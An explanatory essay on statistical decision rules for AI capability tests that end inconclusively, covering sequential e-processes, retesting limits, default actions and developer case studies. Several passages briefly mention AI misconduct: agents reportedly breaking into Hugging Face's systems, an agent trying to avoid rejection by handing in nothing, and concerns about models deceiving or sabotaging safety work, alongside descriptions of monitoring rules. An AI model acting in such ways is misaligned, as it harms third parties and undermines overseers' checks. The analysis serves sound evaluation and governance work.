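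Cho and Sun's remedy for repeated scoring either releases an answer or abstains. They first collect wrong answers that received high scores. Each new score gets a p-value based on how many of those wrong answers scored at least as high, and a formula converts the p-values into an e-process. If the e-process reaches 20 in time, the system releases the answer. They tried this on Python problems with a small coding model that wrote ten candidate programs per problem. The release rule saw only some of the tests, while a larger hidden set determined whether a program was correct. The rule released fewer wrong programs prematurely than rules based on confidence or stable scores.

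The 5% guarantee requires that new wrong answers tend to score no higher than the stored wrong answers. Cho and Sun show how the error grows when this condition is slightly violated. If the distribution of p-values drifts by up to 1 percentage point and no step can multiply the evidence by more than 5, the error limit rises from 5% to about 8% after ten steps. An e-process corrects for the choice of when to stop testing, but not for any errors in the measurements.

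Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, apply similar mathematics to the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This chance can only fall as testers discover more failures. Their method computes an upper bound on it that holds throughout the test with 95% confidence, and the developer stops once the bound drops below a chosen limit. On data from real coding sessions, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to drop below a limit of 10%. Part of the wait was unavoidable because the true chance began at about 15%.

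This design allows only a pass or more testing, never a fail. Li and colleagues prove that, for any method with the same guarantee, the wait for a pass can be arbitrarily long if the true chance is just below the limit. They also report that using a cheap, error-prone grader for most of the labelling, and collecting reference labels (those treated as correct) for only a sample of sessions, reduced the number of reference labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

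### Retesting in drug factories

Drug manufacturers have long faced the temptation to test again. Before a batch leaves the factory, a laboratory checks a sample against set limits, such as those for the amount of active ingredient. The FDA's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006, revised 2022) explains what to do when a result falls outside those limits.

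The laboratory must first investigate. If it finds a clear error of its own, such as a badly calibrated instrument, it may discard the result and repeat the test. If it finds none, the investigation widens to the manufacturing process. The laboratory may retest the original sample, preferably with a different analyst, but a written procedure must set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the laboratory may not change it in response to the results. The guidance condemns "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the sample passes. If a retest passes but the original bad result remains unexplained, the people who decide on the batch must consider both results.

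The guidance concerns results that look like fails, but its treatment of old data also suits inconclusive results. A developer should discard trials only for a documented fault that would have justified discarding them whatever the result. If a broken tool made the model fail 40 trials, those trials should be discarded, even though this makes the test harder to pass. Developers have more reason to look for faults after a disappointing result, but checking only then biases the remaining data. Requiring the same checks after every test would reduce this bias.

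Capping the number of retests does not by itself keep the error rate at 5%. With five fresh tests agreed in advance, a model at the threshold still has a 20% chance of passing, unless the developer also divides the 5% among the tests.

### Which earlier data still count

The methods above apply only if the model and the test stay the same. If a developer improves the test or changes the model after an inconclusive result, the old trials don't measure the same thing as new ones.

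| Next step | Earlier trials in the pass test | Earlier trials in the fail test |
|---|---|---|
| More trials of the same model with the same test | keep | keep |
| Better elicitation of the same model | start again | keep |
| A changed model | start again, apart from cases the change leaves alone | start again, apart from cases the change leaves alone |

If the developer runs more trials of the same kind, it should keep all the data, including the data from the inconclusive test. Discarding that data wastes trials and, as the first table showed, inflates the error faster than keeping it does.

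If the threshold refers to what the model can do under strong elicitation, trials with weak elicitation can support a fail but not a pass, because they understate the model's ability. Suppose 200 trials with weak prompts give 12 successes, and 200 with better prompts and tools give 26. The pooled rate is 9.5%, which is below the threshold, but it does not justify a pass because it includes the weak-prompt trials. The rate with better prompts and tools is 13%.

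Trials run with weaker elicitation can still support a fail. If the model's true rate is at most 10% under the best elicitation, it is at most 10% under weaker elicitation too, so every trial meets the condition the fail e-process requires. The tester can also switch to more promising prompts partway through. The tester can't freely switch to easier tasks, though, because that would raise the success rate without revealing more ability. Li and colleagues allow the mix of tasks to change if the tester knows by how much and reweights the results.

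Each restart of the pass test brings a new chance of a false pass, so the developer needs to limit the total chance across all versions of the test. The developer could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving each time. The model would then pass if the evidence reached 40 in the first version, 80 in the second or 160 in the third. The total chance of a false pass stays below 5% however many times the developer improves the test.

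A changed model has a new true rate, which generally can't be estimated reliably from old trials. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replaying 99 recorded episodes of an AI agent working in a sandboxed computer, using both the original model and a replacement. The original reproduced all 99 episodes and the replacement reproduced none, so testing had to begin again.

For a narrower change, testers can reuse old records in many cases. Zhao and colleagues studied gates that block an agent's risky actions and let it try something else. In any episode where the new gate would never have acted, the recorded outcome still applies. Only the other episodes need new runs, which can start from a copy of the system saved just before the gate would have acted. This works only if the change doesn't affect the agent in other ways. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, more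 episodes ended early than the old records predicted.

Researchers set a harm limit of 25% and a minimum task success rate of 37%, then tried to approve two gates using 7,200 recorded episodes. The records alone were inconclusive. They put the harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second, and both ranges included the 25% limit. Rerunning the unsettled episodes gave harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8%, so the researchers rejected the first gate and approved the second. Live tests led to the same decisions, with harm rates of 28.8% and 16.5%.

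Zhao and colleagues also describe a sequential test for such reruns. It certifies the change when the evidence that harm is below the limit reaches $1/\alpha$, and stops without certifying it when the opposing evidence is strong enough or no unsettled episodes remain. Stopping without certifying can mean that the change is harmful or that there is too little data, so the developer would need a separate fail test to tell which.

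Their theory shows that reruns are efficient because they concentrate on the episodes where the answer is unknown. With 5% error levels, and treating the shares from the records as exact, certifying the second gate on harm alone would take at least 17 reruns on average, compared with 106 fresh live episodes. But if reruns could misstate the harm rate by 26 percentage points, no number of them would be enough to certify the gate.

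A developer who tests many versions also needs to limit the total error across them. Allowing 0.5% per version keeps the total for ten versions within 5%. With 200 trials, each version would then need 9 or fewer successes to pass, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass about 45% of the time instead of 80%. More trials per version would bring that back up to 80%. A developer who expects to make many small changes is therefore better off finishing them before the formal test than testing after each one.

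## What should the rule require while a result is inconclusive?

After an inconclusive result, a developer may plan more trials. The *default action* is what the rule requires the developer to do with the model in the meantime, such as holding it back or releasing it with restrictions.

The rule should specify the default after an inconclusive result because the default changes what the error levels protect against. Under the 200-trial rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 10% has a 3.2% chance of release if the developer must hold it back after an inconclusive result, and a 95.7% chance if the developer may release it.

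### Four defaults

The strictest default is to act as if the model had failed. The uncertainty then hurts the developer and the people who would have benefited from the model. Cole and McBride (2004), in *Assessing impacts of dredge spoil disposal using equivalence tests*, call this kind of approach "proof of safety" and contrast it with "proof of hazard", which presumes that an activity is harmless until data show otherwise. They counted sea life off New Plymouth, New Zealand, before and after a trial dumping of 47,000 cubic metres of sand, at six sites in its path and six farther away. The data showed neither harm nor safety, so the answer depended on who had the burden of proof. Even if the sand had no effect, they would have needed about 80 sites in each group for an 87% chance of proving it safe. Whoever wants to dump the sand has a reason to pay for those sites under proof of safety,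 but is better off with six under proof of hazard.

The best argument against this default comes from nuclear power. American rules used to treat a reactor's safety system as out of order if the operator had missed a scheduled test of it, which led to unnecessary shutdowns. *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), a letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reactor operators, calls that rule "overly conservative" because the vast majority of such tests show that the system works. This argument depends on a long record of good results, which a new AI model that is more capable than its predecessors doesn't have.

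At the other extreme, the developer may act as if the model had passed. The public then bears the risk, usually without having agreed to it. This policy is sensible when the possible harm is small and reversible and nearly every model turns out to be acceptable. If the test measures how often a chatbot gets shop opening hours wrong, a month's delay probably does more harm than the errors. But if the test measures a dangerous capability, attackers may do serious damage before the developer withdraws the model, and nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

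A third option is to keep the present state, so that a released model stays in use and an unreleased one stays unreleased. Who this disadvantages depends on whether the test takes place before or after release. The NRC chose this option, with a time limit, in its 1987 letter. An operator that has missed a test may have up to 24 hours to carry it out before any shutdown requirement applies. In one plant's operating conditions, the NRC allows a longer delay if the test's normal interval is longer than 24 hours, but requires a risk evaluation for any delay over 24 hours. If the operator still hasn't done the test when the delay ends, it must immediately declare that the plant does not meet the operating condition.

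Keeping the present state while a result is inconclusive avoids disrupting a service over a doubt that a quick test might resolve. But the developer can choose what the present state is. A company that releases a model before testing it could keep it on the market after an inconclusive result, while a more careful company that tests first would have to wait.

The fourth default is to release the model with intermediate safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or access for approved customers only. American law on new chemicals works in a similar way. Govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reach one of three conclusions before a company may manufacture a new chemical. If the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, manufacture may begin at once. If it presents such a risk, the agency must act to protect against it.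 If the information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, the agency must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary. The company may then manufacture the chemical only in compliance with that order, including while it develops the missing information.

Restricted release splits the cost. The developer loses some customers, and the public bears whatever risk gets past the safeguards. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much gets past. In the earlier loss example, releasing a model above the limit cost 100 and an inconclusive result cost 2, which here is the cost of holding the model back. Suppose that restrictions cost 0.5 and prevent 90% of the harm. If $q$ is again the probability that the true rate is at or above the threshold, the expected losses are

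$$\text{full release: } 100q\qquad \text{restricted release: } 0.5+10q\qquad \text{hold back: } 2$$

Restricted release is the best of the three when $q$ is between about 0.6% and 15%. With 200 trials and the uniform prior, that range corresponds to 10 to 15 successes. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the range shrinks to between 1% and 3%, and restricted release is best only at 11 successes.

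A developer rarely knows whether its safeguards prevent 90% of the harm or half of it, so the safeguards need their own tests. Restricted release can also become permanent if the developer never finishes testing, and it has little reason to finish if restricted release earns nearly as much as full release.

### How a small test can serve the developer

With 20 trials and a 10% threshold, a model fails the test if it succeeds in at least five trials. A model with a true success rate of 20%, twice the limit, does so only 37% of the time. No model can pass, because even zero successes leave an upper bound of 13.9%. The table gives the chance of full release for this model and for a safe one, both when the default for inconclusive results permits release and when it blocks release.

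| Trials | True rate 20%, default permits | True rate 20%, default blocks | True rate 5%, default permits | True rate 5%, default blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 50 | 44% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 13% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 200 | 1.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 80% |

A default that permits release rewards the developer of a dangerous model for testing less. The developer could guarantee release by running a single trial. A model at the threshold has a 10% chance of succeeding in one trial, so even a success would be too weak as evidence to count as a fail. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calls a check uninformative "as a matter of arithmetic" if it cannot detect a problem however bad the problem is. It asks whoever runs such checks to declare in advance when a result will count as uninformative.

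If an inconclusive result blocks release, no developer can get a model released with a 20-trial test. Running 200 trials raises the safe model's chance of release from zero to 80%. The developer of the dangerous model gains almost nothing from more trials, though it could still try to lower the measured rate by using weak prompts.

Statisticians have studied the same conflict in drug approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) warns that companies may exploit a regulator who ignores their profit motive. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug does not work. A trial costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of getting the drug approved by luck. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and does not run the trial, but at $1 billion it expects to gain $40 million and goes ahead. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*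 (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how the regulator's standard affects whether companies take part and what they report, and checks the model against data on drug approvals.

In general, testing a product that ought to fail is profitable if

$$P(\text{release})\times\text{value of release}>\text{cost of testing}$$

If the chance of release is 5%, a test is worth running only if the release is worth more than 20 times what the test costs. At the 63% chance in the table, 1.6 times is enough. Tests of AI systems can also be very cheap. One audit in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* took 504 model sessions and cost $61. At that price, the cost of testing alone won't deter anyone.

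Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this analysis to companies that can stop testing whenever they like. They show how to reward evidence in stages without making it profitable to test a bad product. If the company pays $C$ to enter and receives $r_j$ when its e-process reaches $a_j$, the rewards must satisfy

$$\sum_j\frac{r_j}{a_j}\le C$$

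This condition follows from Ville's inequality, and a regulator could use it for a staged release. Suppose restricted release is worth $2C$ and requires evidence of 5, while full release adds another $10C$ and requires evidence of 20. The sum is $0.4C+0.5C=0.9C$, so the condition holds. If full release added $40C$, it would need evidence of at least 67.

This makes the required evidence rise with the value of the release, unlike a fixed 5% level. But it only removes the profit from testing a bad product. It doesn't limit the harm if such a product passes, and it relies on an estimate of the developer's earnings. Chugg and colleagues also let the regulator commit in advance to a stopping rule, such as a fixed budget or review period, and the guarantee still holds.

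### When the evaluator tests too little

If an inconclusive result blocks a model by default, an evaluator can stop any model by running too few trials. An outside evaluator could do this deliberately by stopping after 20 trials, which are too few for any model to pass. An evaluator with too little money might do the same without meaning to.

Such delays have built up under the chemicals law, which since 2016 has required a formal determination from the EPA before anyone may manufacture a new chemical. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *New Chemicals Program* (2025) says that the agency met the initial 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. Of 19 manufacturers interviewed, 16 described delays, and six said these gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The 19 were not a representative sample, and GAO did not verify everything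 they said. A companion page, GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*, adds that the new chemicals may be safer than those already on sale. An AI rule could similarly keep an old model with poor safeguards in use while its replacement was delayed in testing.

The statute has provisions to discourage delay. The agency may extend a review by at most 90 days in total, must publish its reasons, and can be challenged in court. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fees, unless the company withheld information or caused the delay. A missed deadline doesn't become an approval, because the agency must still make a determination and the company still may not start manufacturing. But judging by GAO's figures, a refund is too small a penalty to get reviews done on time.

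A minimum standard for the test would help more. The rule could require the evaluator to plan enough trials for a clearly acceptable model to pass 90% of the time. If that model's true rate is 5%, the plan needs 239 trials. If the evaluator does not run them, the developer should be able to pay another approved evaluator to finish the same plan.

### Why the result is inconclusive

Requiring more trials helps only if the result was inconclusive because there were too few. The rule should therefore require every inconclusive verdict to include the reason for it.

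| Reason | Typical sign | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trials | the bounds run from well below the threshold to well above it | run more of the same trials, up to a preset limit |
| Incomplete or invalid test | missing records, broken tools, failed checks on the equipment | repair the test and repeat the affected trials |
| Weak elicitation | a second team gets a higher success rate, or testers miss an ability they know a model has | improve the prompts and tools, then restart the pass test |
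| True rate close to the threshold | a large test leaves both bounds near the threshold, one on each side | stop adding trials, and change the model or keep it restricted |

The confidence bounds help show whether a result is inconclusive because there were too few trials or because the true rate is near the threshold. Two successes in 20 trials give bounds of 1.8% and 28%, which leave the true rate very uncertain. Twenty successes in 200 give the same observed rate, but the bounds are about 6.7% and 14.2%. If the developer's indifference zone runs from 5% to 15%, the second result places the true rate inside it, and further trials may never produce a verdict.

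The Discovery Certification Protocol, the system of audits in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, checks whether an AI agent's research result depended on the experiments the agent ran. Fresh agents receive the same starting information, but not the experimental results, and try to match the original score. In two audits on real data, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals, none of 96 attempts succeeded. The 99% upper bound on the success rate was 0.0468, just below the limit of 0.05, so both audits passed this part of the protocol.

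The inconclusive verdicts came from an optional part that tests whether truthful feedback from experiments improves the result. In the yacht audit, the reason given was "audit incomplete", because a protected record had changed during a control comparison. In the radar audit, the reason was "statistical uncertainty", because the interval for the difference in the control comparison had to lie within ±0.10 but ran from −0.095 to 0.129.

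The report on a test should list every reason the result is inconclusive, because naming only one can hide another problem. Besides an intact record, the yacht audit required a lower bound of at least 0.30 for the benefit of feedback, and the interval for that benefit ran from −0.078 to 0.571. A developer that repaired only the record would therefore get a second inconclusive result.

The protocol's two labels also don't cover all four rows of the table. A deliberately undersized audit, with only two attempts by fresh agents, received the label "audit incomplete", although its problem was too little data. Weak elicitation has no label. The controls in the yacht and radar audits checked only that an agent could copy a marker from a file and finish its task, so they provide little evidence of whether it was performing at its best. The researchers also ran and checked these audits themselves,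 without the independent review that the protocol requires for a formal certificate.

When a test is inconclusive because the developer has not supplied evidence it controls, such as logs, the developer should face the same restrictions as after a fail until it supplies that evidence. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an automatic checker that can answer "pass", "reject" or "incapacity", but may answer "incapacity" only if someone has called it incorrectly or a protected reference file is missing or unreadable. An empty or malformed submission does not count as incapacity, so an agent cannot escape rejection by handing in nothing. In a capability test, the verdict should stay inconclusive when logs are missing, because their absence does not show that a model is dangerous. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), would even halt development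 if adequate tests were not ready in time.

An inconclusive success rate can also hide a finding that calls for immediate action. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. One verified case may justify restricting access, whatever the overall rate.

### What to settle before the test

A usable clause has to fix six things before the first trial.

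1. **The default action.** It should cover models already in use as well as unreleased ones, so that nobody gains by releasing first.
2. **The budget for further tests.** This includes the maximum number of trials and the points at which the evaluator will check the results. In the Discovery Certification Protocol, every audit that starts uses up part of the error allowance, even if it ends incomplete. The budget should also say how to score a trial that runs out of time, because counting it as a failure by the model makes a pass easier.
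3. **The deadline.** The clause should say what happens if the developer causes a delay and what happens if the evaluator does.
4. **The decision-maker.** Palia and colleagues want a named person to explain why the remaining uncertainty is tolerable, and to state the restrictions, the monitoring, the expiry date of the decision and the events that would reopen it. That person should not profit from the release.
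5. **Disclosure.** *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) found that a set of software checks recorded "pass" whether a check had found nothing or had never run. A test report should keep these apart. It should also describe the attacker that testers had in mind and how much effort they spent, since Palia and colleagues note that the observed rate depends on both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts redactions that protect sensitive information, but not ones that hide findings merely because they are unfavourable.
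6. **The final state.** This applies if the result is still inconclusive at the end. It must be no better for the developer than the default action, or the developer will gain by waiting.

### A clause for the running example

The following clause is for an unreleased model with a threshold of 10%. The 60 days and seven days are only illustrations.

> The evaluator runs 200 trials and, if the result is inconclusive, 800 more. The model passes with 11 or fewer successes in the first 200, or 81 or fewer in all 1,000. It fails with 30 or more in the first 200, or 120 or more in all 1,000. Until the model passes, the developer may give access only to testers whom the regulator has approved. After a fail, that access ends too. The evaluator finishes within 60 days. If it does not, the developer may have another approved evaluator complete the same plan. Before confirming any verdict, the regulator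 checks the records and the elicitation against published criteria. The evaluator replaces invalid trials, and a test with inadequate elicitation cannot produce a pass. Within seven days of each check, the evaluator publishes the counts, the methods and every reason for an inconclusive result. If the result is still inconclusive after 1,000 valid trials, or if the developer causes the test to miss its deadline, access remains limited to approved testers until a changed model passes a new test.

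The cut-offs use a 2.5% error level on each side at each of the two checks, so the chance of a false pass is at most 5% in total. A model with a true rate of 5% passes about 70% of the time after 200 trials and almost always by 1,000. A restarted test, or a test of a changed model, needs its own share of the 5%.

Suppose the model succeeds in 16 of 200 trials. The result is inconclusive, so only approved testers have access while the evaluator runs the other 800 trials. If the model succeeds in 74 of the 1,000 trials overall, it passes and the developer may release it.

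In a second case, the model succeeds in 9 of 200 trials, which looks like a pass. The regulator then checks the trials and finds that the model's web browser was not working in 60 of them, none of which succeeded. The evaluator repeats those 60 trials and gets four successes. The total is now 13, two more than a pass allows, and testing continues.

The third model succeeds in 20 of the first 200 trials and 103 of all 1,000. Its bounds are about 9% and 12%, so its true rate is probably close to the threshold, and the model stays restricted until the developer changes it. The clause disadvantages models just under the threshold most. A model with a true rate of 9% would end up inconclusive and restricted about 80% of the time.

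A regulator could soften this by allowing restricted release for the lowest inconclusive counts. With 85 successes in 1,000, the probability that the true rate is at least 10% is about 6% under the uniform prior. By the loss figures above, restricted release would then be better than holding the model back, provided the safeguards do prevent 90% of the harm. With 103 successes, the probability is about 64%, and holding the model back is clearly better.

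## What have AI developers done when they could not rule a capability out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have released models without knowing whether the models had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. They based their decisions on test scores, expert opinions and comparisons with earlier models. Some of the tests had cut-offs, but none of the published decisions followed from a statistical rule with error levels set in advance.

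Under both companies' policies, a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The developer may still release it if those safeguards are good enough, so a fail has milder consequences than in the running example.

### Claude Opus 4: one pass, one fail and one result in between

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which can show that it has crossed one. These correspond to the pass and fail tests in a three-outcome rule. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations, because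 rule-in evaluations typically need trials with human participants. With few fail tests, a model close to the threshold is likely to get an inconclusive result.

Three of the biological tests had published limits on both sides:

| Test | Acceptable | Of concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | 2.8× or less | 5× or more | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
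| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The uplift is the ratio of the average scores with and without the model. In the virology tasks, the model worked through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus and had five attempts. Anthropic's rule for these tasks had an explicit middle zone, from 50% to 80%, that called for more evaluation.

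Taken at face value, Opus 4's three scores are a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result, while Sonnet 4's are a pass and two inconclusive results. Under the suite rule described earlier, one fail is enough to fail the suite, so Opus 4 would have failed and Sonnet 4 would have been inconclusive. Anthropic was one step more lenient with each model, concluding that it could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities for Opus 4 and that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

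One reason for this leniency is that the suite rule suits tasks that are each dangerous on their own, whereas building a biological weapon requires success at many steps. Another is that Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including a report from expert testers that it performed much like its predecessor. But a score in the middle zone had no fixed consequence. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both had scores there, and only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards.

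The planning trial also shows why a score below the limit may not be enough. The average scores were 25% ± 13% without a model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the two averages and $s_0$ and $s_1$ their standard errors, the standard error of the uplift on a logarithmic scale is approximately

$$SE(\ln U)\approx\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_0}{m_0}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s_1}{m_1}\right)^2}$$

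The "±13%" could be a standard deviation, a 95% margin or a standard error. The corresponding 95% upper bounds on Opus 4's uplift are about 3.4, 4.0 and 6.3, all above the acceptable limit of 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass. For Sonnet 4 the bounds are about 2.3, just under 2.8, and 4.4, so the trial showed it to be below the limit only if the "±" is a standard deviation or a 95% margin.

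Other tests were harder to interpret. Anthropic gave little weight to a set of virology questions because an earlier model, which it considered safe under the old safeguards, had already exceeded the threshold, set at the average expert score of 22.1%. Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, raises a similar doubt and asks whether the evaluations supported the ASL-3 decision.

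The policy had a written default for this situation. According to Anthropic's summary when it released Opus 4, the company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". Anthropic called its decision precautionary and said the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the quoted wording required ASL-3 once Anthropic had failed to make that determination. Anthropic's discretion was in deciding what counts as "sufficiently far", and the summary gives no number for this.

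In the meantime, customers could use Opus 4 with filters that blocked help with biological weapons, and Anthropic tightened its protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, because moving up one level might not have been enough for a model whose capabilities were unresolved.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return to the old safeguards if they proved sufficient, but it set no deadline for deciding.

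### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but decided to treat it as if it had.

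The evidence was mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. On questions about practical know-how, all the models tested beat a strong individual expert's score of 63% but not the experts' consensus score of 80%. Seven outside experts rated the model's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that complete beginners would still lack practical skills. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

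The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the result is moderate evidence of an improvement, but it does little to show whether ChatGPT agent had reached High.

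OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, so a series of seemingly minor gains could carry a model across. In the running example, if the true rate rises from 6% to 7% between two models, and each gets 200 trials, the increase will be statistically significant only about 11% of the time. A developer that compares each model only with the last could miss most of these steps and pass the 10% threshold without noticing. Testing each model against the threshold avoids this problem.

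OpenAI also notes in the system card that its confidence intervals can be too narrow, particularly for small sets of questions, because they leave out part of the variation between questions. It treats its scores as lower bounds on what the model could do with better tools or prompts.

OpenAI activated safeguards despite lacking definitive evidence, according to Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company (Fortune, 2025). The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

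In August 2025 OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026 what began as a provisional decision about one product had become the company's usual practice, and it described a new model as "treated as High" in biology "like other recent models".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that could only clear a model

That new model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had judged the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High but expected models to reach it soon.

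OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning in more detail than the other cases do. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It used one benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each. A model that missed any threshold lacked something an attacker would need. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three thresholds.

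OpenAI called good results on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests left out things such as active defenders. The tests could therefore produce a pass (if a model missed a threshold) or an inconclusive result (if it met all three), but they could not show that a model had reached High.

Under this design, falling below just one threshold is enough to clear the model, so each extra test raises the chance of a false pass, unlike under the suite rule. Suppose a model has all three skills and each test has a 5% chance of failing to detect the skill it measures. The chance that at least one test wrongly clears the model is then about 14% if the tests are independent, and could be as high as 15% if they are not. Keeping that chance to 5% would require an error level of about 1.7% for each test.

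OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough for High, but it scored only slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on the benchmark for consistency. The benchmark used 34 real software vulnerabilities with three attempts at each. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102. If this score kept the older model below the threshold, the model could easily have fallen short by chance. With independent attempts, a model with a true success rate of 90% would score 87% or less about 22% of the time.

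The improvement was clearer in simulated attacks on computer networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed eight. But a scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This rule is cautious about safety because it counts abilities that the model shows only rarely. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would complete a scenario 81% of the time.

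The results of outside tests were less alarming. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of network attack challenges, 72% of vulnerability challenges and 53% of challenges that involved evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular used different software to run it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the tasks in a harder set of multi-stage attacks.

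OpenAI released the model with monitoring, restrictions on suspicious-looking accounts, and identity checks for people who often used its riskier abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but chief executive Sam Altman called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" in cybersecurity. Altman described an inconclusive result as a fail, which is cautious but hides the uncertainty.

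OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then disagreed over which safeguards the High designation required. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that its framework required these only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A forum post from July 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*, had already complained that it was unclear which capabilities would trigger these safeguards. The issue returned in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

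OpenAI has said that later models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were assessed at High. The unresolved question about GPT-5.3-Codex mattered less after more capable models replaced it.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days

OpenAI's next case involved the Critical level and ended with a definite answer. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

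On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements, let other work continue, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky behaviour.

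OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The slowdown was partly a response to Astra and partly a response to some of OpenAI's other agents recently breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Much of the work with Astra was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

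OpenAI's monitoring has its own rule for unresolved alerts. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule applies to individual alerts, not to the question of what the model can do.

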